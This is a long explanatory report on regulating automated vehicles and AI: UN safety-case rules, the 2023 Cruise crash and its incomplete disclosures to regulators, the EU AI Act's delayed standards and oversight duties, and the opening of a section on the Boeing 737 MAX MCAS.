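The first two standards show why one was not enough. ISO 26262 addresses faults, and a camera that works perfectly but is dazzled by the sun has none. UL 4600, an American standard, is the closest to what the UN rules require. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for the car's performance. Philip Koopman, an engineer who helped to write it, also wrote an article about it, "What to include in an autonomous vehicle safety case", which *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) cites. In July the working group discussed further references for the guidance, including SAE documents on measuring driving performance, but GlobalAutoRegs does not list UL 4600 among them.

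The Alliance wanted regulators to accept compliance with established standards wherever these cover the same ground as the UN rules, so that makers would not have to document the same work twice. This seems reasonable for the reliability of a brake controller, for example, but it would not work for the safety case as a whole. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that makers can no longer justify releasing an automated car just by collecting the documents that standards call for. Under the UN rules, the maker must also argue that the pieces add up to a safe car, and the authority decides whether that argument is convincing. In practice, the maker therefore proposes the standard by which the authority will judge its car.

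### Objections to safety cases

Consumer Reports worries that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". Under No. 185, an approval authority reviews the case and can run its own tests, so this is mainly an American problem. NHTSA does not approve cars before sale, and a maker could write a case that nobody outside the company reads until after a crash. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA or independent experts to check the claims, and AAMVA wants third-party reviews and public summaries.

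The UN text requires an independent review, but the Alliance noted that the draft did not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers who are organisationally separate, as ISO 26262 does. It argues that external reviewers would need access to trade secrets, that there may be too few of them, and that it is unclear who is responsible if a reviewer approves a dangerous car. A regulator could solve these practical problems, for example with confidentiality agreements and a list of qualified reviewers. They are not evidence that a company's own staff would be as willing as outsiders to fail a product.

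The Alliance also wants to stop plaintiffs from using a maker's internal safety analyses as admissions in court. Engineers may well record fewer doubts if they expect lawyers to quote them, and a safety case without recorded doubts is of little use. But an injured person may need those records to show that the maker knew about a defect. A workable compromise might be to let courts order disclosure of the analyses but bar their use as admissions.

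A more theoretical objection is that nobody can reliably quantify confidence in a safety case. Suppose the motorway car's case depends on 20 claims and an assessor is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all 20 claims are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the claims are either all true or all false, it is 95%. The assessor will rarely know which is closer to the truth, and the 95% is itself a judgement. Carmakers make a version of this objection when they complain that the draft never specifies how many scenarios are enough and so creates an "infinite test space".

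The best reply is that the rules do not depend on a single number. An assessor can look for serious doubts that the maker has not answered, and monitoring can reveal some that everyone missed. A fixed list of scenarios would be easier to apply, but makers would then design cars to pass the list. These are reasons to prefer safety cases to the alternatives, but two assessors could still disagree. The British government has found that some requirements in No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement.

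Assessors may also lack the expertise. The Alliance asserts that no jurisdiction can assess safety cases in the depth the rules call for. The EU has some experience, since a regulation has required makers of fully automated vehicles since 2022 to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk and to have a safety management system. The new workshop lets authorities share what they learn. Britain has also raised the idea of approving a driving system separately from the car, so that assessors need not re-examine it for every model, though it warned that this could blur legal responsibility.

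The Alliance proposes that the United States audit documents and concentrate on enforcement after release. This would let cars reach the road sooner, but auditors would still need the expertise to understand a safety case, whether they review it before or after a crash.

Mutual recognition makes the shortage of expertise more serious. When Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for authorities also apply to countries that receive approved cars, Britain replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. A maker could therefore have its safety case assessed by the least demanding authority and sell its cars in every country that applies the regulation. This seems the strongest objection to No. 185.

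The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, described the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. The forum seems to agree, as a second working group starts on 7 December 2026 in The Hague and has until January 2029 to deliver amendments. Its topics include safety cases, remote assistance and systems that use a single neural network.

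### The United States and China since June

Neither country appears to have written Global Technical Regulation No. 26 into binding national law by early December 2026. On 31 July, NHTSA instead began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. It asked for comments by 31 July 2027 on a list of possible chapters, which include safety management systems, safety cases, remote assistance and the design of controls and displays. It plans to release drafts chapter by chapter.

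Requiring a safety case through American vehicle standards would be awkward, because federal standards must be objective and concern how the vehicle performs, and a safety case is a document. The Alliance, which supported adopting the global regulation, suggests requiring safety cases through a separate regulation, much as NHTSA already requires crash reports. Until NHTSA introduces such a requirement, a company that sells only in the United States can ignore No. 26, but one that also wants to sell in Europe will probably have to write a safety case anyway.

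China was further along with a national rule, at least on paper. In January its delegate told the forum's working party that China's regulation followed the draft global text, with additional and more detailed provisions. Since June, China and Britain have jointly liaised between the implementation workshop and the new working group. A July proposal would confirm the guidance's references to two Chinese national standards, one on functional safety and one on hazards that arise without a fault, as examples of what an assessor can use.

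## The 2023 Cruise crash and the duty to inform regulators

Under the UN rules, regulators depend on carmakers to report what goes wrong once a car is on the road. Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), had the video, sensor logs and engineers it needed to explain its worst crash within hours. But when it briefed state and federal regulators the next day, they did not learn that its car had dragged a woman along the street.

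Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed over 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator. The lawyers interviewed no regulators, and GM was also their client. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the lawyers quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but reported none of GM's. Their conclusions about what people intended therefore need checking against official documents.

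### The collision

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan and a Cruise car with nobody on board pulled away side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again and dragged her roughly 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

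Exponent's summary suggests that the car might have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Philip Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) cites the same analysis to show that braking when she landed would have avoided contact. The published figures support Koopman's claim. She landed about 6.6 metres ahead of the car, which was travelling at 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s). Braking to a stop at 8 m/s² takes about 4.2 metres, which leaves 0.3 seconds for the software and brakes to respond. The car took over half a second to send a braking command.

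The Cruise car could easily have stopped in time if it had reacted when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. That was 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car's own impact, when it had about 23 metres to go. With a one-second reaction and moderate braking at 5 m/s², it would have needed about 14 metres to stop.

Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. If regulators had compared the car with a human driver only on whether a collision occurred, it might have passed. But Exponent also found that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating.

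### Why the car moved again

The car moved because its software misjudged where it had hit her:

1. To locate an impact, the software checked where it had just been tracking nearby objects. The woman was so close that the car's own body hid most of her from its lidar (laser) sensors. They could see only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane.
2. The software placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.
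3. For a frontal impact with a person, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed put. The side impact triggered a milder response, which was to pull over and stop in the outermost lane.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane. But its digital map had the lane's edge mislabelled, so the software did not accept the spot and drove on to find another.
5. The woman's body made the wheels slip. After about four seconds of movement, the software detected a mismatch between the wheels and began to stop the car. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

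A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never detected that anyone was under the car. Better pedestrian recognition alone would not have fixed this, because the software already treated anything it hit that was not a vehicle as a possible person. Locating her correctly mattered more than classifying her as a pedestrian.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. This was the kind of design shortfall that ISO 21448 covers. Pulling over is normally a safety feature, since a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff before moving after such a collision. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected when the car was already moving.

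### What Cruise told people

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer worked out from the car's data that it had moved with the woman underneath, and posted this in a company chat channel with 77 members. At 6:28 a.m., staff received a link to a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the dragging. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the first briefing. Senior managers were preoccupied with news stories that blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan. They chose not to correct the company's account, and staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact.

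In the briefings, Cruise's plan was to play the video and wait for questions:

| Audience on 3 October | What Cruise showed or said | How the dragging came out |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A video that kept cutting out; no mention of dragging | Cruise sent the full video that afternoon |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed: Cruise says the full video, the DMV says one that ended at the first stop; no mention of dragging | Another agency told the DMV |
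| City transport agency, police and fire department | The full video, with no technical problems | Officials noticed the movement and asked about it |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which authorises paid rides | A phone call that left out the dragging; Cruise says it offered the video, the official says it did not | Cruise sent the video on 19 October |

An NHTSA official emailed Cruise before the meeting to ask how the car had moved after the impact and whether the system could tell that someone was trapped, although a Cruise executive later argued that the agency could have asked questions. When an official asked again in the meeting, a Cruise engineer replied that both the remote staff and the sensors could detect a trapped pedestrian. Exponent later found that the software had briefly detected the pedestrian's legs but did not identify or track them. Notes from Cruise's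 preparation that morning describe the car's movement as the "biggest issue candidly".

Leaving out the dragging was worse in the written reports, because a bad internet connection could not excuse it. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, companies had to report such a crash within a day, update the report on the tenth day, and describe "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise left most of the reporting to a paralegal, who had not heard about the dragging when he drafted the first report. The reviewers softened "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting" but did not add the dragging. The second report repeated the account and stated that there were no updates. (Quinn Emanuel dates it to 10 October and NHTSA to 11 October.) Cruise first described the dragging in a written crash report on 3 November, after GM pressed it to do so.

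### Suspension and penalties

| Date | Who acted | Action | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Suspended Cruise's permits to deploy and test cars without drivers | None |
| 20 June 2024 | CPUC | Approved a settlement over withheld information | $112,500 |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA | Signed a consent order over incomplete crash reports | $1,500,000 |
| 14 November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | Announced a deferred prosecution agreement over a false report | $500,000 |

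The California DMV's suspension probably cost Cruise more than the $2,112,500 in penalties. The DMV suspended Cruise because of the car's behaviour after the crash, and because Cruise's failure to disclose that behaviour had made it harder for the department to judge whether the cars were safe. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) set no end date. Cruise soon paused driverless operations everywhere, recalled 950 vehicles for a software change, and cut 24% of its staff. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

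According to Carrier Management (2024), the CPUC penalty was the maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information. Cruise had first offered $75,000. NHTSA's order, announced on 30 September (Chapman, 2024, *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*), also required Cruise to report its mileage by zip code, software updates, traffic violations and the measures it used to judge safety for at least two years. Cruise and NHTSA were to agree on those measures, so the company helped set the standard for its own supervision.

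In January 2024, the law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. The lawyers thought it implausible that Cruise would send NHTSA the full video while trying to hide the dragging from the DMV. But ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Prosecutors can revive the case if Cruise breaks the terms of its agreement with them within three years.

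Companies sometimes accept such agreements to avoid a trial, so an agreement is not equivalent to a jury's finding of intent. Still, the argument about the video does not explain the written reports. An admission to prosecutors also deserves more weight than a favourable finding by a firm that Cruise hired.

### An explanation no display could give

Research on explaining automated cars has mostly concerned the people inside them, but the Cruise car was empty. If it had carried a passenger, a screen might have displayed "Minor collision, pulling over". That message would have passed a check that explanations are faithful to the driving system, because it matched what the software inferred and did. It would still have been wrong, because the car was dragging a pedestrian trapped underneath it.

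To find out what had happened, engineers had to compare recorded video, wheel data and a map. IEEE 7001's scale for accident investigators covers much of this material, and Cruise seems to have recorded plenty of it. The car was fairly transparent to Cruise's engineers by the next morning, but the regulators deciding whether several hundred similar cars should stay on the road needed someone to tell them what the engineers knew.

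The city officials' meeting shows that a video can be enough if it plays properly and people watch to the end. But video is a poor method to rely on, as some Cruise employees recalled that DMV officials had looked away from the screen, shocked by the first impact. Cruise could have avoided the problem by also stating in one plain sentence what the video showed.

NHTSA had the full video by 1:40 p.m. on 3 October, about an hour before Cruise filed its first report. When it announced the consent order, the agency said it had found the omission by watching the video. The written account still matters, because other agencies and people who later study the reports may not have seen the video.

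### Crash reports and criminal offences

NHTSA wrote the American reporting rule itself, as an order to named companies with a standard form. No expert committee set a technical standard for what a good report contains. Some Cruise staff thought the form required them to describe only the collision. Quinn Emanuel disagreed, and the words "post-crash details" make that interpretation hard to support.

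NHTSA has since relaxed the order. Since June 2025, companies have had five days instead of one to report a serious crash, such as one that kills someone, sends someone to hospital or involves a pedestrian. They report less serious crashes of driverless cars monthly, and only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The San Francisco crash would still count as serious. Five days would have given the engineers' findings time to reach the paralegal, but Cruise left out the dragging again after more than a week, so a longer deadline alone would not have made the report complete.

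Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it a crime for companies in its authorisation scheme to give the government false or misleading safety information, or to withhold information they must provide. Individuals can face up to two years in prison, or up to 14 if someone dies or is seriously injured by the kind of danger the information concerned. Cruise's omissions came after the woman was injured, so in a case like this the heavier penalty would apply only if the same fault later killed or seriously injured someone else.

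The offences will have little effect until the authorisation scheme is running. As of June 2025, the British government planned to run small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 and to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

A reporting order specifies what a company must send and when, and gives regulators information about ordinary crashes as well as scandals. Making it an offence to withhold information gives managers a personal reason to check what the company sends, which might have helped at Cruise, where senior lawyers left the ten-day report to a paralegal. But such an offence needs a clear duty to provide information, so Britain will still have to specify what companies must report.

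### Secrets, burden and crash counts

The Cruise case suggests that redaction can largely address companies' objection that detailed disclosure reveals trade secrets. Exponent's published analysis has large redactions covering how the sensors and planning software work, yet a reader can still learn about the side-impact error, the mislabelled map and the brief stop. The redactions did keep Koopman from seeing which way the woman was moving when the Nissan hit her. Regulators can also receive confidential material without publishing it, so protecting trade secrets is a better argument against full publication than against telling the regulator.

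Investigating every scraped bumper is a real burden for a large fleet, and that is a reason for a damage threshold and simpler reports for minor crashes. But the burden is a weak excuse for leaving out the main facts of a serious crash, since the sentence Cruise eventually added about the dragging was only 18 words long.

Crash counts are the hardest problem. Cruise described this as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. If such injuries occur randomly at a steady rate, one in five million miles is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from one in about 900,000 miles to one in about 200 million. Counts also depend on how well companies detect crashes. A robotaxi operator that records everything may report bumps that a carmaker never hears about. A count would also record this crash as one collision that a hit-and-run driver started, without showing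 that the car's own decision had made it worse.

These are good reasons not to rank companies by raw totals, but they also support Consumer Reports' call for mileage figures, along with a full account of each serious crash. NHTSA demanded mileage from Cruise only after the company had broken the rules.

Regulators could also rely less on companies' honesty. NHTSA (2026) told Congress that it was researching independent trip recorders for automated vehicles. A recorder that Cruise did not control could have shown on the night of the crash that the car had stopped and then moved another six metres, though investigators would still have needed Cruise's engineers to explain why.

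## The EU AI Act and the standards it waits for

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is broader than the reporting order that Cruise broke, which covered one kind of machine and required reports only to the regulator. The Act covers many kinds of AI, from hiring software to the vision system of a surgical robot, and sets separate duties towards the organisations that use a system, the people who oversee it and the people it affects. It leaves most of the detail to technical standards. By early December 2026 only one of these standards had legal effect, and the EU had postponed most of the duties, partly because the other standards were late.

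### Requirements in law, details in standards

Since 1985, EU product laws have stated "essential requirements" and left European standards bodies to work out the technical details. The AI Act applies this method to AI that it classes as high-risk. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must manage risks, use suitable data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs, inform the organisations that will use the system, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider also needs a quality management system, similar to the safety management system in the UN rules for cars.

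An engineer cannot test for "appropriate", so the requirement goes through four steps, which the European Commission set out in a reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026:

1. The Commission asks a European standards body to write a standard for particular articles.
2. Experts draft it, the public can comment, and the national standards bodies vote.
3. The Commission checks the result against the law and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
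4. From then on, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the articles it covers.

A provider can show compliance without following the standard, and an authority can rebut the presumption of conformity that comes with following it. In practice, whoever departs from the standard has to justify doing so.

Standards also affect who checks a system. A provider of hiring software assesses its own system. A provider of biometric identification may do the same if it has applied harmonised standards. Otherwise, it needs an outside assessor. While the Act was still a draft, *Trust, Regulation, and Human-in-the-Loop AI* pointed out that it relied on "yet-to-be-defined AI assurance standards".

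### Which autonomous systems it covers

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The first route applies when the AI is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law on that product requires third-party assessment. The second covers listed uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

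Until July 2026, the Act's product rules brought many robots directly under the Act, because most robots are machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then moved machinery to the list of sectors that keep their own rules, which already included cars and aircraft.

| System | Main law | How the high-risk requirements reach it |
|---|---|---|
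| Software agent that screens job applicants | AI Act | Directly, from 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety component in a surgical robot | AI Act and medical device law | Directly, from 2 August 2028 |
| Warehouse or delivery robot | Machinery Regulation | The Commission must add matching requirements, to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Driverless car or automated aircraft function | Vehicle or aviation law | Future rules in those fields must take them into account |

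A care robot could fall on either side of the line, depending on whether regulators treat it as a medical device or a machine.

The amending law also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people or property. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. A fault in the software could produce carbon monoxide, so the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat it as a safety component.

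Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) summarises two rules in the same draft guidelines that are useful for regulating software agents. Systems that together influence one decision about a person count as a single system, so a company cannot escape the Act by splitting the work among agents. A high-risk system also stays high-risk even if a person checks its output.

### Three recipients

The Act's main duties to inform people about high-risk systems are in three articles. A "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system.

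| | Article 13 | Article 14 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Provider | Provider, through the design | Deployer |
| Who benefits | Deployer | The person who oversees the system | A person subject to a decision |
| What they get | Instructions, including the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks | Means to understand, doubt, override and stop the system | The AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
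| What the duty presumes | They can turn performance figures into a policy for using the system | They have the time, skill and authority to disagree with it | They know AI was involved and can judge the decision from its main elements |

Article 13 is the most specific. It requires instructions that cover, among other things, foreseeable circumstances that could cause harm, performance for particular groups where appropriate, oversight measures, expected lifetime, maintenance, and how to read the logs. This partly answers Winikoff and colleagues' complaint that the IEEE 7001 scale for users leaves out how well a system works.

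But reading such instructions takes skill. Suppose they list hiring software's agreement with a panel of recruiters as 91% across all applications and 84% for those from people with long career gaps. If one applicant in five has a long gap, the software gets 16% of these people wrong and about 7% of everyone else, so the first group faces more than twice the error rate. An employer has to do this calculation with its own mix of applicants to see the difference.

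Article 13 does not cover private owners. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, a law firm's guide, quotes the Act's definition of a deployer, which excludes personal, non-professional use. A nursing home that uses a high-risk care robot is entitled to the instructions, but someone who buys the same robot for a parent is not, at least under this article. Bystanders are not entitled to them either, but another article requires systems that interact with people to make clear that they are AI, which is closer to the lowest level of IEEE 7001.

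### Whether an overseer can oversee

Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that overseers can notice anomalies, remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the machine, interpret the output correctly, disregard it, and bring the system to a safe stop. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities.

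*Legal Provocations for HCI* (Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree, 2022) presents the draft Act as a challenge to interface designers. Research on explainable AI mostly tries to make a model's reasoning intelligible, whereas the draft also required tools with which people can monitor a system and intervene. The paper also notes that the Act treats trustworthiness as the legally enforceable management of risks to health, safety and rights. This definition is more concrete than most, but a system that complies may still not be trustworthy if the standards are weak. The paper analyses the legal text and does not test how well people oversee AI systems.

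Evidence from cars suggests that overseers are poor judges of their own readiness. When Liang and colleagues gave drivers a harder task before a takeover, the drivers' safety margin shrank, but they did not ask for significantly more warning. Recruiters' or nurses' reports that they feel in control of a system are therefore weak evidence that they are.

Logs of what overseers do can also be misleading. Suppose hiring software rejects 1,000 people, 40 of them wrongly. One reviewer overturns 30 rejections, and 28 of these were mistakes. Another, bored and under pressure to look diligent, overturns 30 at random and catches about one mistake. Both have an override rate of 3%. To tell them apart, the employer would have to mix in applications for which it knows the right answer and count how many errors each reviewer catches. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure whether oversight works,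 but a standard for it could require a test like this.

Deployers must assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In July 2026 the EU relaxed a more general duty on staff knowledge of AI. Companies must now support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### The right to an explanation

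The applicant whom the software rejected has to rely on Article 86. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person similarly seriously, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The words "they consider", as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, make the person's own view of the harm decisive. This matters because professionals and the public disagreed about what counts as harm in the focus groups that Hatherall and colleagues ran.

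An adequate answer might be: "Our software ranked you 212th of 340 applicants, and a recruiter read the top 50. The ranking depended mostly on years in a similar job, and you had one." The applicant learns from this what role the AI played and roughly why they were not selected, but not whether the ranking predicts job performance well or how it performs for people like them. The employer should have some of that information from its Article 13 instructions but has no duty under Article 86 to pass it on. Hatherall's participants also wanted answers about the future, such as what the organisation would do differently, but Article 86 covers only the decision already taken.

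The right has several limits:

- It covers only the listed uses of AI, and not critical infrastructure. Someone hit by a delivery robot would have to get an explanation through an investigation or a lawsuit.
- It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.
- The article covers decisions taken "on the basis of" the AI's output, but a recital in the preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, a law firm's copy of the text, refers to decisions based "mainly" on it. An employer could argue that its recruiter gave the ranking little weight.

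The last limit fits poorly with Article 14. Human review does not take a system out of the high-risk category, but under the recital's narrower reading it could mean that the applicant is not owed an explanation, and this is easier to argue the better the review looks on paper.

### Why the standards are late

Two private European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021 to write AI standards. The European Commission formally requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the committee missed this deadline and then another in August 2025.

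This is partly because the committee began work before the Act was final. The final Act appeared in July 2024, 14 months after the request, and the Commission had to issue a revised request in June 2025. The drafts also had problems. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of them and criticised their structure and scope, the level of detail in the technical requirements, and how the standards fitted together.

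The European Commission also considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international management standard for AI, could satisfy the Act's quality management requirement. It found the standard unsuitable because the standard and the Act rest on different ideas of risk. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include uncertainty about a company's own goals, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. Under the ISO standard, a company could manage the risk of losing customers well while paying little attention to the people its software rejects.

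The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the board supervising CEN and CENELEC's technical work adopted two decisions in autumn 2025 meant to help the committee deliver. A year later, one standard had completed the process. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had cited EN 18286, on quality management systems, in the Official Journal. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that complying with the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, the quality management requirement.

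That presumption does not extend to Articles 13 and 14. A provider that follows EN 18286 should have orderly procedures for designing and testing its hiring software, but authorities will not presume from this that recruiters can interpret the rankings. The standards on transparency, logging and human oversight were still in development in October. The Commission's request does not cover Article 86, so courts and authorities will probably have to decide what makes an explanation "clear and meaningful".

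### The new dates

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Its preamble attributes the delay to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The requirements will apply to listed uses, such as hiring, from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, 12 months later than planned. These dates are fixed, so the requirements will apply even if the standards are late again, unless the EU changes the law a second time.

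There is a reasonable case for waiting for the standards. Without them, each company would have to guess what "sufficiently transparent" means, and authorities in 27 countries might disagree about the answer. But some of the experts who write the standards work for companies that gain from delay. That is a reason to worry about tying the law to the committee's progress, though it is not evidence that anyone stalled.

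Many systems will not have to comply by the new dates. A high-risk system that is already on the market on the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers a whole model, so a company that lawfully sells one unit of a surgical robot in July 2028 can go on selling identical units for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

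This clause also seems to make Article 86 ineffective for now. The EU did not postpone the right to an explanation, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the exemption removes both users and makers of existing systems from the Act's scope, and every hiring system in use today entered the market before December 2027. Read literally, the clause leaves an applicant rejected this winter with no right under Article 86. A court might interpret it more generously, but the employer would still have to explain the decision without the instructions that Article 13 will eventually require the provider to supply.

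If the standards fail, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", and systems that follow them are also presumed to comply. In February 2026 it was not planning any, though it was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

### Private committees and questions of rights

A standard for the AI Act must settle some questions that are not technical. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 from one group and 30 from the other meet its requirements. Hiring software selects exactly those 80. It would pass a bias test that compares error rates, because it made no errors in either group. But a test that requires the less successful group's selection rate to be at least four-fifths of the other's would fail it, because 30% is three-fifths of 50%. To pass the second test, the employer would have to accept ten people who fall short of the requirements or turn away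 13 who meet them. People disagree about which test is fairer. If a standard specified one of them, a committee of experts would largely be making that choice for employers across Europe, although courts could still find discrimination.

*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, objects to this kind of delegation. It argues that standards bodies should not define ethical values or fundamental rights, and that laws should be detailed enough to leave these bodies little discretion. The objection has legal weight because the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law. In 2024 the court ruled that the public interest requires access to them.

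The Commission replies that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes highly technical people and industry expertise. It also points to safeguards: seven of its officials follow the committee as non-voting observers, its own staff check each standard before citing it, and the Parliament or a member state can object afterwards.

The argument from expertise is strong for questions such as how to measure accuracy reproducibly. It is much weaker for how large a difference in accuracy between men and women is acceptable, because engineers have no special authority on that question. The safeguards don't fully solve this problem. The Commission checks whether a standard matches the law, but says it cannot otherwise interfere with the technical content. If the law requires only an "appropriate" level of something, standards with very different thresholds could pass that check.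 It would be sensible to leave test methods to the committee and have the Commission or legislators set the thresholds that affect rights.

### Who is in the room

It is hard to find out who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, told the European Commission (2025) it had identified 143 participants in JTC 21. More than half came from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% from civil society. The Commission later cited a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. According to the questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together make up more than half.

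The two counts cannot both be right if they classify the same people in the same way. Experts labelled "independent" in one may be labelled consultants in the other, or the membership may have changed. Outsiders cannot check, because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and the Commission has no official figures. The code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal who said what, or whom they work for, when they use information from outside the official minutes.

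Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and release minutes and working documents. The Commission answered that drafts are not law until it cites them, that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, and that conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own advisers would exclude companies whose knowledge the committee needs. The need for that knowledge is a good reason to let industry experts take part, but it doesn't justify hiding who employs them.

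On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more open procedures and made several suggestions for doing so.

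Groups outside industry have a larger role than usual in standards work. Trade unions lead the inclusiveness group, which has met since 2023 and publishes a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group and started a task force on AI and consumers in April 2025. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for quality management, the subject of the one standard now cited. The children's rights group 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies, also take part.

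The EU helps to pay for interest groups' work on standards. In an average year it gives ANEC about €1.37 million, the environmental group ECOS €833,000, the trade unions €366,000 and Small Business Standards €1.65 million. This money covers all their standards work, from toys to machinery, not just AI. The Commission's evaluation found that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process and with uneven access at the national level. The national level matters most at the end, because national standards bodies cast the formal votes.

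## What pilots are told: the Boeing 737 MAX and Europe's aviation rules for AI

Article 14 of the AI Act relies on a person overseeing a machine to notice a fault and stop it. Boeing relied on pilots in much the same way when it designed the 737 MAX. On 29 October 2018 a MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia and killed 189 people, and on 10 March 2019 one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed and killed 157. In both crashes, an automatic function that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual kept pushing the nose down.

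### A function pilots had not heard of

The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit further forward, so the nose tends to rise when the plane is already flying nose-high. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. MCAS used one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a single bad reading could trigger it in ordinary flight.

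Each activation moved the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, which took about nine seconds. The tail could move a little under five degrees in that direction, so two unopposed activations would take it to its limit. Pilots could reverse the movement with a thumb switch, but if the sensor was still wrong, MCAS started again five seconds after they let go.

The early design of MCAS was much weaker and worked only at high speed. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the manual and the training, on the grounds that it operated only far outside normal flight, and the FAA agreed. Boeing was extending MCAS to low speeds at about that time, and the FAA officials responsible for pilot training learned of this only after the first crash. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development &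 Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short, having promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

### The four-second pilot

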